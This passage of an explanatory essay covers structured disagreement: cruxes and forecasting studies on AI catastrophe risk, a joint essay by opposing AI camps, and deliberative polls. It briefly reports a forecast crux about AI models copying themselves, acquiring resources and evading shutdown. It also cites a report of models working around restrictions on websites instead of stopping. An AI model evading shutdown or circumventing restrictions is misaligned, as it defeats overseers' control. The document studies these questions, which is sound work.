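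The opponents also chose questions they could test, which were narrower than the disputes that had brought them together. Simon and Ehrlich disagreed about the future of humanity but bet on the prices of metals such as tungsten. Cogitate's researchers wanted to know what consciousness is, but they measured where and when the brain responds to a picture. None of the collaborations tested an evaluative premise, such as how much environmental damage a richer population would justify. They show that opponents who dispute a fact can work together productively if they share a procedure for investigating it. They provide no evidence about disputes where the sides lack such a procedure or differ mainly over values, and little about disputes over events decades away. Many of the questions in an adversarial collaboration on the risks of AI concerned such distant events.

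## Disputes about the risks of AI

Some researchers think AI could wipe out humanity this century, and others think this is very unlikely. They can't rely on waiting to settle the matter, because there may be no survivors if the first group is right. Several groups have therefore tried to find out where the two sides disagree, and whether anything in the next few years could bring their views closer.

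### Double cruxes

The two councillors shared a crux, the state of the embankment. In the *double crux* technique, two people look for a question that they disagree about and whose answer would change both their conclusions. They then investigate that question instead of the original dispute. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to Duncan Sabien, who described it in 2017 while working at the Center for Applied Rationality, an American organisation that runs workshops on reasoning.

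Suppose Nadia wants governments to halt the training of more powerful AI models, and Tom does not. Nadia would change her mind if she learned that models cannot evade being shut down, and Tom would change his if he learned that they can. This question is a double crux, and they can start looking for a way to test it. But if Tom opposes the halt because he thinks other countries would ignore it, the answer could change only Nadia's mind, and they have to keep looking for a question that could change either of their minds.

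People can use the technique without first agreeing on the facts, since its purpose is to find the factual disagreement that matters most. They do need to know what would change their minds, which may be difficult. Reber and colleagues had language models forecast 59 basketball games and 15 other events many times. They asked models in advance which factual questions the forecasts would disagree on, and compared the answers with the questions on which the forecasts actually split. The two lists matched less often than they would have by chance. The experiment tested only language models, but a study of AI risk found that people's predictions about their own minds can also be wrong.

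### What a crux is worth

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, looked for cruxes that people could expect to learn something from, so it took account of how likely each answer was. An event that would alarm everyone is a poor crux if nobody thinks it will happen. The study listed such events separately as "red flags".

Suppose someone puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25 percent. She thinks there is a 20 percent chance of some reassuring event by 2030, such as several leading safety researchers becoming much less worried. If it happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2 percent. If it doesn't, her estimate will rise to 29.7 percent. These figures are consistent because they average out to her present estimate:

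0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

She therefore has a small chance of lowering her estimate by 18.8 points and a large chance of raising it by 4.7 points. On average, her estimate will move about 7.5 points up or down.

Percentage points are a poor measure for very small risks, because a move from 0.1 to 0.2 percent doubles the risk but looks like nothing. Rosenberg and colleagues used a logarithmic measure instead. A person who gives an event a probability of *p* has this much uncertainty about it:

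uncertainty = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Uncertainty is 0 for someone who is certain and 1 for someone at 50 percent. The value of a crux is a person's current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty she will have once she knows the answer. If she puts the probability of catastrophe at 25 percent, her uncertainty is 0.811. It will be 0.335 if the crux event happens and 0.878 if it doesn't, which averages 0.769 when weighted by the probability of each outcome. The crux is therefore worth 0.042, or about 5 percent of what she would gain by learning whether the catastrophe will happen.

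A crux that is informative to each person separately may not reduce their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate an almost perfect crux for resolving a disagreement with two hypothetical people, Alice, who puts the risk of extinction at 1 percent, and Bob, who puts it at 40 percent. Both think extinction is 90 percent likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1 percent likely otherwise. They disagree only about the chance of such growth, which Alice puts at 1 percent and Bob at 44 percent. In 2030 they will agree almost completely, whether or not the growth has happened. The researchers hoped to find a similar question for real people who disagree about the risk.

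### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, brought the two sides together in April and May 2023. Nine of the 11 sceptics were *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, and the other two were subject experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of them.

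The organisers asked participants how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and held video calls, in which each had to summarise the other's view before they looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the participants then made forecasts on the most promising.

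The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Argument explains only part of this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because of how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring, just after the release of GPT-4. The journal *Risk Analysis* published an article on the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025.

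The best crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The researchers illustrate its value with a typical pair they call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake, a sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
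| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

To estimate the future gap, Rosenberg and colleagues combined the pair's two forecasts about the tests into a single probability of about 22 percent. Weighting the two possible gaps by that probability gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points. The researchers report 21.5 because they calculated the reduction on their logarithmic scale. By either figure, the best question that 22 people found in eight weeks would remove only about a twentieth of this disagreement.

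The expected convergence comes from the more likely outcome, in which the testers find nothing and Yael becomes a little less worried and moves closer to Blake's view. If the testers find the dangerous abilities, Yael will become more worried, Blake will hardly change his mind, and the gap between them will grow.

Sceptics about AI risk can be open to evidence and still reasonably expect, given their own estimates, not to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent cannot consistently think there is more than a 10 percent chance of ever putting it above 1 percent, because the average of their possible future estimates would then exceed 0.1 percent. The median sceptic said that a positive result from METR would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1 percent, but gave such a result only a 1 percent chance.

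The participants also disagreed about what some events would mean, as Ruth and Owen did about the kiosks. One such event was the world economy growing by more than 15 percent in a single year by 2070. The median concerned participant gave this a 43 percent chance, and the median sceptic gave it 2 percent. If it happened, ten of the 22 participants would think a catastrophe more likely, eight would think it less likely, and four would not change their estimates. Some took such growth as a sign that powerful AI was coming, and others as a sign that people had learned to control it.

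### Whom the participants trusted

Of the questions due to be answered by 2030, each group would learn most from the one about whether people like themselves had changed their minds. These people were superforecasters for the sceptics and five named safety researchers for the concerned participants. If at least three of the five researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6 percent, while the median sceptic's would stay the same. However, the researchers would probably not change their minds, and the concerned participants would then become more worried, so the question would be likely to push the groups further apart.

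This is what one would expect from Elga's rule when people don't consider each other epistemic peers. One sceptic said that the safety researchers seemed to think very differently, so a change in their views was not obviously a reason to change one's own. Rosenberg and colleagues trace the difference to what the groups count as good evidence. The concerned participants gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, such as the argument that a more intelligent species tends to drive others to extinction. The sceptics distrusted such arguments and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly.

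In a survey at the end of the project, each group listed much the same arguments for the other side as that side had given for itself. Some participants still complained of being misunderstood, but the two groups were not simply misunderstanding each other. The project therefore identified much of what divides them, though it hardly changed their estimates. It also produced a test that most participants would accept as relevant, though the test is weak.

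The figures for individual cruxes are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. Participants spent about ten minutes on most questions. The organisers asked twice how likely an existential catastrophe would be if two AI disasters, the second larger than the first, happened before 2030. After ten minutes' thought, the median answer among concerned participants was 37 percent. After about an hour, it was 17 percent, which is below the group's starting estimate. Concerned participants also said that new policies would rarely change their estimates much, but several of them gave policy as the main reason for the changes they did make.

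The narrow definition of a catastrophe may also exaggerate the dispute. One reader of the Institute's summary thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general, and found the emphasis on extinction misleading. But the definition explains only some of the gap. When asked about AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, the median concerned participant gave a probability of 32 percent and the median sceptic gave 1 percent.

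### What the two groups agreed on

Both groups expected AI to become very capable. The median sceptic thought it 90 percent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically important areas of thinking, and the median concerned participant said 88 percent. The groups also gave similar probabilities, 30 percent for the sceptics and 40 percent for the concerned, that AI would cause at least one severe harm in the next thousand years, from a list including extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a collapse in human well-being.

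They disagreed about when. These are the median probabilities for the same list of harms in each period:

| Period | Sceptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |

The columns don't add up exactly to the totals because each figure is a separate median. The sceptics also expected AI to take much longer to displace humans as the main force shaping the future. Their median date was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. Some sceptics thought that a few essential tasks would still need people, or that robots would lag far behind software.

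Groups that give similar totals over a thousand years may still disagree about the risk. Someone who expects most of the danger after 2100 has reason to think later generations will be better placed to deal with it. Still, several sceptics called their own estimates alarmingly high. One thought a 1 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity justified the same policies as a 25 percent chance. For that person, both figures are above the threshold for action, as the councillors' flood forecasts were when the barriers were cheap.

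### How the forecasts have fared

Most of the forecasts from 2023 run until 2030, but the sceptics came from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, and some of its questions now have answers. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts on 38 of those questions with what happened. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent. On average, across that result and three other tests of AI, superforecasters gave the progress that occurred a 9.7 percent chance, and experts 24.6 percent.

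On this evidence, the superforecasters were worse at predicting AI progress. But across all the tournament's subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and a person's accuracy was unrelated to how much long-term risk they saw. So although checking factual claims might have helped Ann decide how far to trust Beth, the answers so far give little guidance about whose forecasts for 2100 to trust.

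One of the 2023 questions was whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving the Collatz conjecture, any of David Hilbert's unsolved problems, or any of the Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had released a proof of it that month, found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The median sceptic about AI catastrophe had thought success on this question 20 percent likely, compared with 10 percent for the median concerned participant.

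A spectacular event can surprise both sides without substantially changing either side's view. Hardly anyone had thought that whether AI solved such a problem mattered much to the main dispute. The median sceptic put the risk at 0.12 percent if AI solved one and 0.10 percent if it did not. Among the concerned, the medians were 20 percent and about 24 percent, respectively.

Another question was whether AI would forecast better than a team of ten superforecasters in 2030. The concerned group's median forecast was 33 percent and the sceptical group's was 19 percent. Ben Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) that a team of ten AI systems was already statistically level with ten professional forecasters in a contest on questions from the summer of 2026. Both groups seem to have underestimated AI's forecasting ability too.

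### Sorting the premises in podcast interviews

Rosenberg and colleagues needed months of their participants' time. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) instead tried to locate the disagreement using existing transcripts of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview programme popular with scientists and technology executives. Language models extracted each guest's conclusions about the effects of AI and the premises behind them, and labelled each premise as factual, causal, definitional, evaluative or a forecast. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their work with the source and produced the final version.

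The models also filled in premises that an argument needed but the speaker had left unstated. Speakers stated about 91 percent of their factual premises but only 57.5 percent of their evaluative ones. People apparently often assume that listeners share their values.

Next, the models paired every optimistic conclusion about a topic with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, and looked for premises that could not both be true. They called a disagreement a *root* if it did not depend on any other, and *derivative* if resolving a root would make it disappear. For instance, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how AI will develop. LeCun expects it to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves, and thinks that nobody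 could ever guarantee control over them. Four of their other disagreements were derivative of the one about gradual progress.

The table gives the average share of root disagreements of each type. The figure in brackets is that type's share of all premises in the arguments, which would also be its expected share of root disagreements if people were equally likely to disagree about every type of premise.

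| Type of premise | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Factual | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Evaluative | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 33.4% of all disagreements, including derivative ones (25.6%) |

In debates about existential risk, speakers argued from facts more than from anything else, but they disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts. Two people in such a debate could accept every current fact and still disagree about most of the issues. This is evidence against the hope that agreeing on the facts will bring people together, if "the facts" means only current facts.

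The debate about relationships concerns AI companions, chatbots that people talk to as friends or partners. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes one, argued that they can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute her measurements but held that contact with real people is preferable. They differed over whether comfort from a machine is as good as comfort from a person, which more research on loneliness would not settle. Evaluative and definitional disagreements were more common in this debate than expected from the base rates, but with only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, neither excess was statistically significant. The contrast with the other debates is plausible, but confirming it would require a larger sample.

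In the debate over existential risk, the finding that people rarely divide over facts holds only if forecasts are counted separately from facts. An earlier version of *Why They Disagree* had no separate category for forecasts, and Koçak and colleagues describe the two as the same kind of claim in different tenses. Together, facts and forecasts make up 44.7 percent of the roots on existential risk, close to their 49.3 percent share of the premises. In the companionship debate, they still make up only 17.6 percent of the roots, compared with 46.3 percent of the premises.

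The models' labels are also debatable. LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree over whether the historical pattern, in which people find countermeasures to each new technology, applies to risks that allow no second chance. The models classed this disagreement as factual, but it could equally well be classed as a forecast. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 extracted arguments they checked, but they were checking only the extraction, and deciding which of two disagreements is the root takes more judgment than finding a premise in a transcript.

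All the material comes from one programme, whose host asks technical questions of guests with technical backgrounds. Trade unionists or clergy might raise more disagreements about values. The guests also never answered each other, so nobody could withdraw a careless remark or point out a misunderstanding. Speakers tend to cite facts they expect the audience to accept, so a low rate of factual disagreement may partly reflect their choice of facts.

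Koçak and colleagues point out that the 2023 collaboration also traced the dispute to causes and forecasts rather than morals. This is weaker support than it seems, because the collaboration's main question asked for a probability and so gave people little occasion to disagree about values. If the organisers had asked how much economic growth people would give up to reduce the risk by one percentage point, they might have found a dispute about values as well.

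### A joint essay by two opposing camps

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass humans. The same month the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. At a workshop that July, members of both camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, then drafted a joint essay, which all of them revised and published that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

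Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland still disagree widely with Narayanan and Kapoor about the long term. The first three gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. They expect progress to accelerate sharply once AI can do AI research by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor think that such systems will have to learn from real-world experience, which is slow, and that people will do many jobs better than the best AI for at least 50 years. Both groups accept that if strong AGI did arrive within a decade, Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a "normal technology" would have been wrong.

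The two camps nevertheless endorsed the same policies. They agreed that nobody had found a way to make AI systems reliably behave as people intend, and that companies and governments should not let current systems control anything critical, such as nuclear weapons. They wanted developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models, and the law to protect whistleblowers. They also wanted governments to acquire technical expertise and to watch for any company that was secretly using AI to improve AI very quickly. People can support these measures without knowing which camp is right, because the measures are useful either way. The camps still differ over whether such controls would be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in them, while *AI 2027* predicts that they will fail against superhuman systems unless someone finds a way to make those systems reliably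 behave as intended.

### The shared predictions a year later

Some of the essay's predictions are too cautious to test. Its authors said it was *possible* that AI would match or beat human experts on all the leading benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. By December 2026, AI systems had largely solved many of the benchmarks that were hard in 2025, so AI is moving toward that outcome. The authors also said they would not be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes models that took unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Those actions are a sign of unreliability, but they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary booking would go wrong at the end of 2029.

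They expected AI to be at least as important as the internet. More than a billion people already use AI, but that prediction will take longer to judge. They also thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that people would still do most jobs at the start of that year. Both of these predictions have held so far. American unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026).

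Other predictions now look doubtful. The two camps expected that, until strong AGI arrived, AI would mostly be a tool that couldn't work by itself for long periods and would speed up AI research only moderately. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the increase. The two camps could accept that estimate and still dispute whether their prediction has failed, because they never defined a "long period" or said how large an acceleration would be "dramatic".

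One prediction, that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, has clearly failed. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that an unreleased Claude model had found the core of a new algorithm for 3-SAT, a central problem in computer science, with no human input. The result refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many other results in the field. The same month, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the company had mostly given the model a single prompt per problem.

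The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a less clear example of independence because Alpöge guided the approach, though he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." One could also object that people chose all these problems, or that mathematics isn't science because it needs no experiments, but the prediction excluded neither case. A scientist who solves a problem that someone else posed has still made a discovery, and these discoveries came more than two years earlier than predicted.

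### Why agreement between opponents is not verification

When two camps accept the same prediction, its reliability depends on whether they would make the same mistakes, even if they disagree about almost everything else. Suppose each camp gets one in five such predictions wrong. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong about only one in 25. If they always made the same errors, they would both be wrong about one in five, and their agreement would be no stronger evidence than one camp's opinion alone.

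The joint essay was probably closer to the second case. Its writers all followed the same research and had seen what the same models could do in 2025. Superforecasters and experts had also erred in the same direction about the Mathematical Olympiad, despite their different views of the risk. The group kept the claims that no member objected to, so its method could not correct an error they all shared.

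The camps could have agreed in 2025 on what would count as an independent discovery, but they could not check the forecast until one happened or 2029 arrived. They agreed on the forecast without having verified it. People can reasonably argue from such a claim, provided they revisit their conclusions when it turns out to be false. For example, anyone who had used the essay to postpone planning for AI-led research until 2029 would need to reconsider that decision.

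The failed prediction doesn't by itself show which camp is right about the long term. The *AI 2027* camp can treat it as a sign that AI will soon automate research in general. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that a computer can check a proof without any contact with the outside world, so mathematics lacks the obstacle that they expect to slow progress elsewhere. The *AI 2027* camp had said that it agreed "only barely" that strong AGI would not arrive before 2029, which suggests that fast progress should surprise it less. But neither camp published a probability for an independent discovery, or said how far such a discovery would change its mind.

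The essay's shared policies include getting information about rapid progress quickly from companies to the public. But when METR published its estimate, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Two people who both favour transparency may disagree about whether that was right, because the shared policies leave open how much such details would help competitors and how to weigh that danger against the public's interest in knowing.

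## Deliberation experiments

The workshop behind the joint essay on AI brought together a few experts who had volunteered to look for common ground. Political scientists have tried something similar with ordinary voters, inviting them at random to meet for a few days. Unlike respondents in a survey experiment, these voters can question what they hear and answer one another.

### How a deliberative poll works

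The political scientist James Fishkin devised the *deliberative poll* to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe the steps:

1. The organisers draw a random sample of the public and survey its members before they see any material.
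2. A committee of people with opposing views checks a briefing that gives the arguments for and against each proposal.
3. The sample meets in one place, usually for a long weekend, in small groups to which the organisers assign people at random. A trained moderator takes each group through the arguments without giving an opinion.
4. Each group agrees on questions, which it puts to panels of experts who disagree with each other.
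5. Participants answer the original questionnaire again in private. Where possible, a control group that did not attend also answers it twice.

The groups don't vote or try to reach a joint decision. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that discussion tends to make groups more extreme, because members hear mostly arguments for the side they already favour and want to fit in. Fishkin and his colleagues expected balanced arguments and private answers to weaken both effects.

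The briefing also gives participants some shared ground, since people on both sides have approved it, though participants are still free to doubt it. The questionnaires can include factual questions as well as policy questions, which lets researchers measure how much participants have learned.

### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from around the United States met in Dallas for a deliberative poll called America in One Room. All but three finished it. They discussed 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, and rated each from 0 to 10. A control group of 844 voters answered essentially the same questions at about the same times.

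On 26 of the proposals, Democrats and Republicans started far apart, with at least 15 percent of each party at opposite ends of the scale. After the weekend, the parties' average positions were closer on 22 of these, and the change was statistically significant on 18. On another, rejoining a Pacific trade agreement, Republicans moved from opposing it to supporting it, as Democrats already did. The control group hardly changed, so the narrowing was not just an effect of selecting the widest gaps and measuring them again. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 less divisive proposals.

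The parties seldom moved toward each other. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 percent, while Democratic opposition grew. Democratic support for a $15 federal minimum wage fell from 82 to 59 percent, while Republican opposition rose from 63 to 71 percent. Fishkin and colleagues report that participants from different parts of the country worried that a single national minimum would ignore local conditions. That worry involves the causal premise that the same wage has different effects in different places. Someone who wants higher pay for the poor can accept this premise without changing her values.

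The participants also came to like each other's parties more. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35.

*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports that ten months later the participants had largely returned to their earlier policy views, with no clear difference from the control group. One might expect more of the change to last if people had changed their minds because they had learned something important, but they may have forgotten what they learned or heard new arguments during the election campaign. Fishkin and his colleagues reply that a government consulting the public needs to know what people think while the arguments are fresh.

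Voting intentions did differ a year later, when Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among the participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to greater political engagement, since the participants followed the campaign more closely and were more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress. This explanation is uncertain because people who agree to spend a weekend discussing politics may differ from other voters in ways the surveys did not measure.

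### Meta-consensus

A deliberative poll measures how far apart people's opinions are, but people can make progress while still wanting different things. In *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006) call one kind of progress *meta-consensus*, or agreement about what is legitimately in dispute. Its three forms are all less demanding than ordinary consensus.

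| Subject | Ordinary consensus | Meta-consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Values | People agree on which value matters most | They accept that the competing values are all legitimate |
| Beliefs | They agree on what a policy would do | They accept that the competing beliefs are credible and relevant |
| Options | They prefer the same option | They agree on which options are acceptable, or on how to compare them |

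The main example in *The Ends of Deliberation* (Niemeyer and Dryzek, 2007) is a citizens' jury on the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through World Heritage rainforest in the far north-east of Australia. In 2000, the 12 jurors spent four days considering five options, from sealing the road with bitumen to closing it. Closing the road was the first choice of two jurors at the start and seven at the end.

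The jurors had a meta-consensus on values from the beginning. None was hostile to protecting the forest or to helping the isolated communities at the end of the road, and none became so. Their beliefs changed much more. Campaigners had claimed that soil washing off the road was ruining the coral reefs below, and that residents depended on the road for access. On a scale from −4 to 4, the jurors' average agreement with the claim about the reefs fell from 1.4 to −0.8, and with the claim about access from 0.5 to −0.7. They took account of an existing inland route and worried more that the road would open the forest to development.

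By the end they had also come to agree that the choice was mainly between closing the road and keeping it in any condition, although five still wanted to keep it.

In this case, people who already respected each other's values changed their preferred policy along with their factual beliefs. This is encouraging evidence that checking claims can help, but there were only 12 jurors and no control group. The case also shows a weakness of meta-consensus on beliefs, which is that people can agree a claim deserves consideration without knowing whether it is true. Before the jury met, its members had accepted the claims about reefs and access as credible and relevant, but they later rejected both.

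Dryzek and Niemeyer also describe a harder case, in which 60 to 70 people in Colorado met repeatedly to advise the state on preventing HIV. The group included gay activists and fundamentalist Christians who were campaigning against gay rights. One activist refused to continue unless the group treated AIDS as a public health issue instead of a moral one, whereas the fundamentalists thought it was entirely a moral issue.

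The activists and the fundamentalists both already wanted to reduce suffering and death, but this shared goal had not ended the deadlock. They made progress after realising that neither side would change the other's values. They then agreed in writing that prevention methods should suit the range of moral views in a community. Their plan included moral education in schools, which the activists disliked, and sexually explicit material for gay men, which the fundamentalists disliked.

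The fundamentalists still believed that the state should not protect gay people's rights, so the talks did not resolve what Fogelin would have called a deep disagreement. But the two sides reached a decision that both accepted, which makes their disagreement productive by one of the criteria used here.

### Putting the options in the same order

People who want different things may still agree on how the options are related. Suppose three jurors rank three options for a road like the Bloomfield Track:

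- Ines prefers closing it, then leaving it as it is, then sealing it.
- Jack prefers leaving it, then sealing it, then closing it.
- Kim prefers sealing it, then closing it, then leaving it.

If they vote on two options at a time, closing beats leaving by two votes to one, leaving beats sealing, and sealing beats closing. Every option loses to another, a pattern called a *majority cycle*, so the winner depends on which vote they take last.

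The cycle disappears if they all judge the options by how much traffic the road would carry. Leaving the road as it is lies between closing it and sealing it, so Kim, who wants the most traffic, should rank it second. It then beats each of the other options by two votes to one. The three still have different favourites, but their preferences are now *single-peaked*, meaning each person likes an option less the further it lies from her favourite in either direction along a shared line.

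List, Luskin and colleagues (2012), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, compared participants' preference rankings from before and after several deliberative polls. They found that preferences came closer to being single-peaked along one dimension after deliberation. The shift was larger on issues that had received little public attention and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Growing agreement about what people wanted did not fully explain it.

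Such an ordering makes a majority decision less arbitrary, but not necessarily correct. A group could agree to judge the road by traffic and overlook the reefs. The effect can also be small. In the Bloomfield jury, the number of jurors whose rankings fitted the line from least to most access rose only from nine to ten.

### Agreement for different reasons

A group may not need to agree on the reasons for a decision to make it. Sunstein coined the term *incompletely theorized agreement* in a 1995 article of that name for cases in which people accept a decision without sharing an underlying theory. For example, one person may want to protect an endangered species because she thinks humans have duties to nature, and another because the species might yield a medicine. Sunstein thought judges often have to decide this way because they have little time and disagree about fundamental principles.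 Such agreements also let people live together without having to defeat each other's deepest commitments. The two camps in the debate over AI reached this kind of agreement when they backed independent audits while holding opposite views of the future.

Critics object that the hidden disagreement will come back. Dryzek and Niemeyer quote an example from the philosopher Jeremy Waldron about religious toleration. Some Christians support it because each person must answer to God for her own beliefs, some secular liberals because force cannot change what people believe, and followers of John Stuart Mill because they value individuality. Waldron thought that these reasons support different kinds of toleration, and that the differences emerge just when people need the principle to settle a dispute. For instance, someone who opposes religious coercion only because it doesn't work has no reason to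 oppose an effective form of it.

Two groups wanted to keep the Bloomfield Track, but for different reasons. One saw little point in closing a road that already existed and doubted the claims about environmental damage. The other believed those claims but wanted to upgrade the road to stop the erosion. During the jury, the second position disappeared, and so did the agreement. Niemeyer and Dryzek take this as a reason to prefer agreement based on shared reasons, because other agreements can break down when the issue changes or people describe it differently.

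But an agreement ought to weaken if some of its supporters discover that their reasons were mistaken. An agreement based on one shared reason can be even more fragile, because if that reason fails, everyone loses their grounds for agreeing. If researchers found that the endangered species had no medical use, the person who believes in duties to nature would still want to save it.

The disagreement matters most when people have to apply a decision to a case they didn't foresee. To find out whether their agreement will last, they can ask in advance which new facts would make each of them abandon it.

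### Joint fact-finding on Snake River salmon

In *joint fact-finding*, the parties to a dispute investigate the disputed facts together instead of each bringing their own experts and figures. Ideally, they also choose the questions and the investigators together.

By 1995, the US government had listed several salmon populations in the Snake River, in the north-west of the country, as threatened or endangered. Agencies had produced conflicting analyses of how far dams, hatcheries, fishing, damaged habitat and ocean conditions were to blame for the decline. That year the National Marine Fisheries Service, the federal agency responsible for the salmon, started a joint project called the Plan for Analyzing and Testing Hypotheses, or PATH. David Marmorek and Calvin Peters, who facilitated it, described the project in *Finding a PATH toward Scientific Collaboration* (2001).

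About 30 fisheries scientists from a dozen agencies took part, so most of the experts came from the parties to the dispute. Independent scientists worked with them, outside facilitators ran the process, and a separate panel of scientists reviewed the results.

The participants agreed on common data sets and a list of rival hypotheses. They used a single framework to work out how each proposed remedy would perform under each hypothesis. Breaching four dams on the lower Snake River did better across the range of hypotheses than continuing to carry young salmon past them in barges.

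The scientists could not agree on why so many salmon died later, in the estuary and the ocean. If passing the dams or travelling by barge had weakened the fish, removing the dams would save many of them. If a change in the ocean was killing them, removing the dams would save fewer. Like the councillors who disagreed about the embankment, the scientists had found a crux, but they had no inspector who could settle it quickly.

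The Fisheries Service then turned to its own separate analysis, which was less favourable to breaching, and its 2000 plan left the dams in place. They are still there. In 2023 the federal government made an agreement with several tribes and states that included studying how to replace the dams' services, but it withdrew from the agreement in 2025.

PATH was productive because it identified the premise that divided the scientists. It didn't produce a decision, partly because its findings didn't bind the people who had to make one. The dams also generate electricity and let farmers ship grain by barge, and no study of salmon can determine how much those benefits are worth.

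### Facts and personal experiences

All these methods depend on opponents being willing to listen to each other. In *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts* (2021), Emily Kubin, Curtis Puryear, Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray studied what earns that willingness. Across 15 studies, they found that people had more respect for opponents who based their views on personal experience rather than facts, although most people expect citing facts to earn their opponents' respect.

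The studies included surveys on several political issues, face-to-face conversations about guns, comments on YouTube videos about abortion, and transcripts of 137 television interviews. Experiences worked best when they were relevant to the issue and involved harm. A person who supports gun control because a relative was shot seems rational even to someone who opposes gun control, because everyone understands wanting to avoid harm. In moral disagreements, people were also less likely to doubt an opponent's experiences than an opponent's facts.

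Respect alone doesn't make a disagreement productive. People can respect an opponent without identifying a premise or changing a belief, although respect may keep them talking long enough to do so. One person's experience is weak evidence about how often something happens. Wee's vaccine sceptic relied on such stories, but a statistic that earns less respect may still be a better guide to whether a vaccine is safe.

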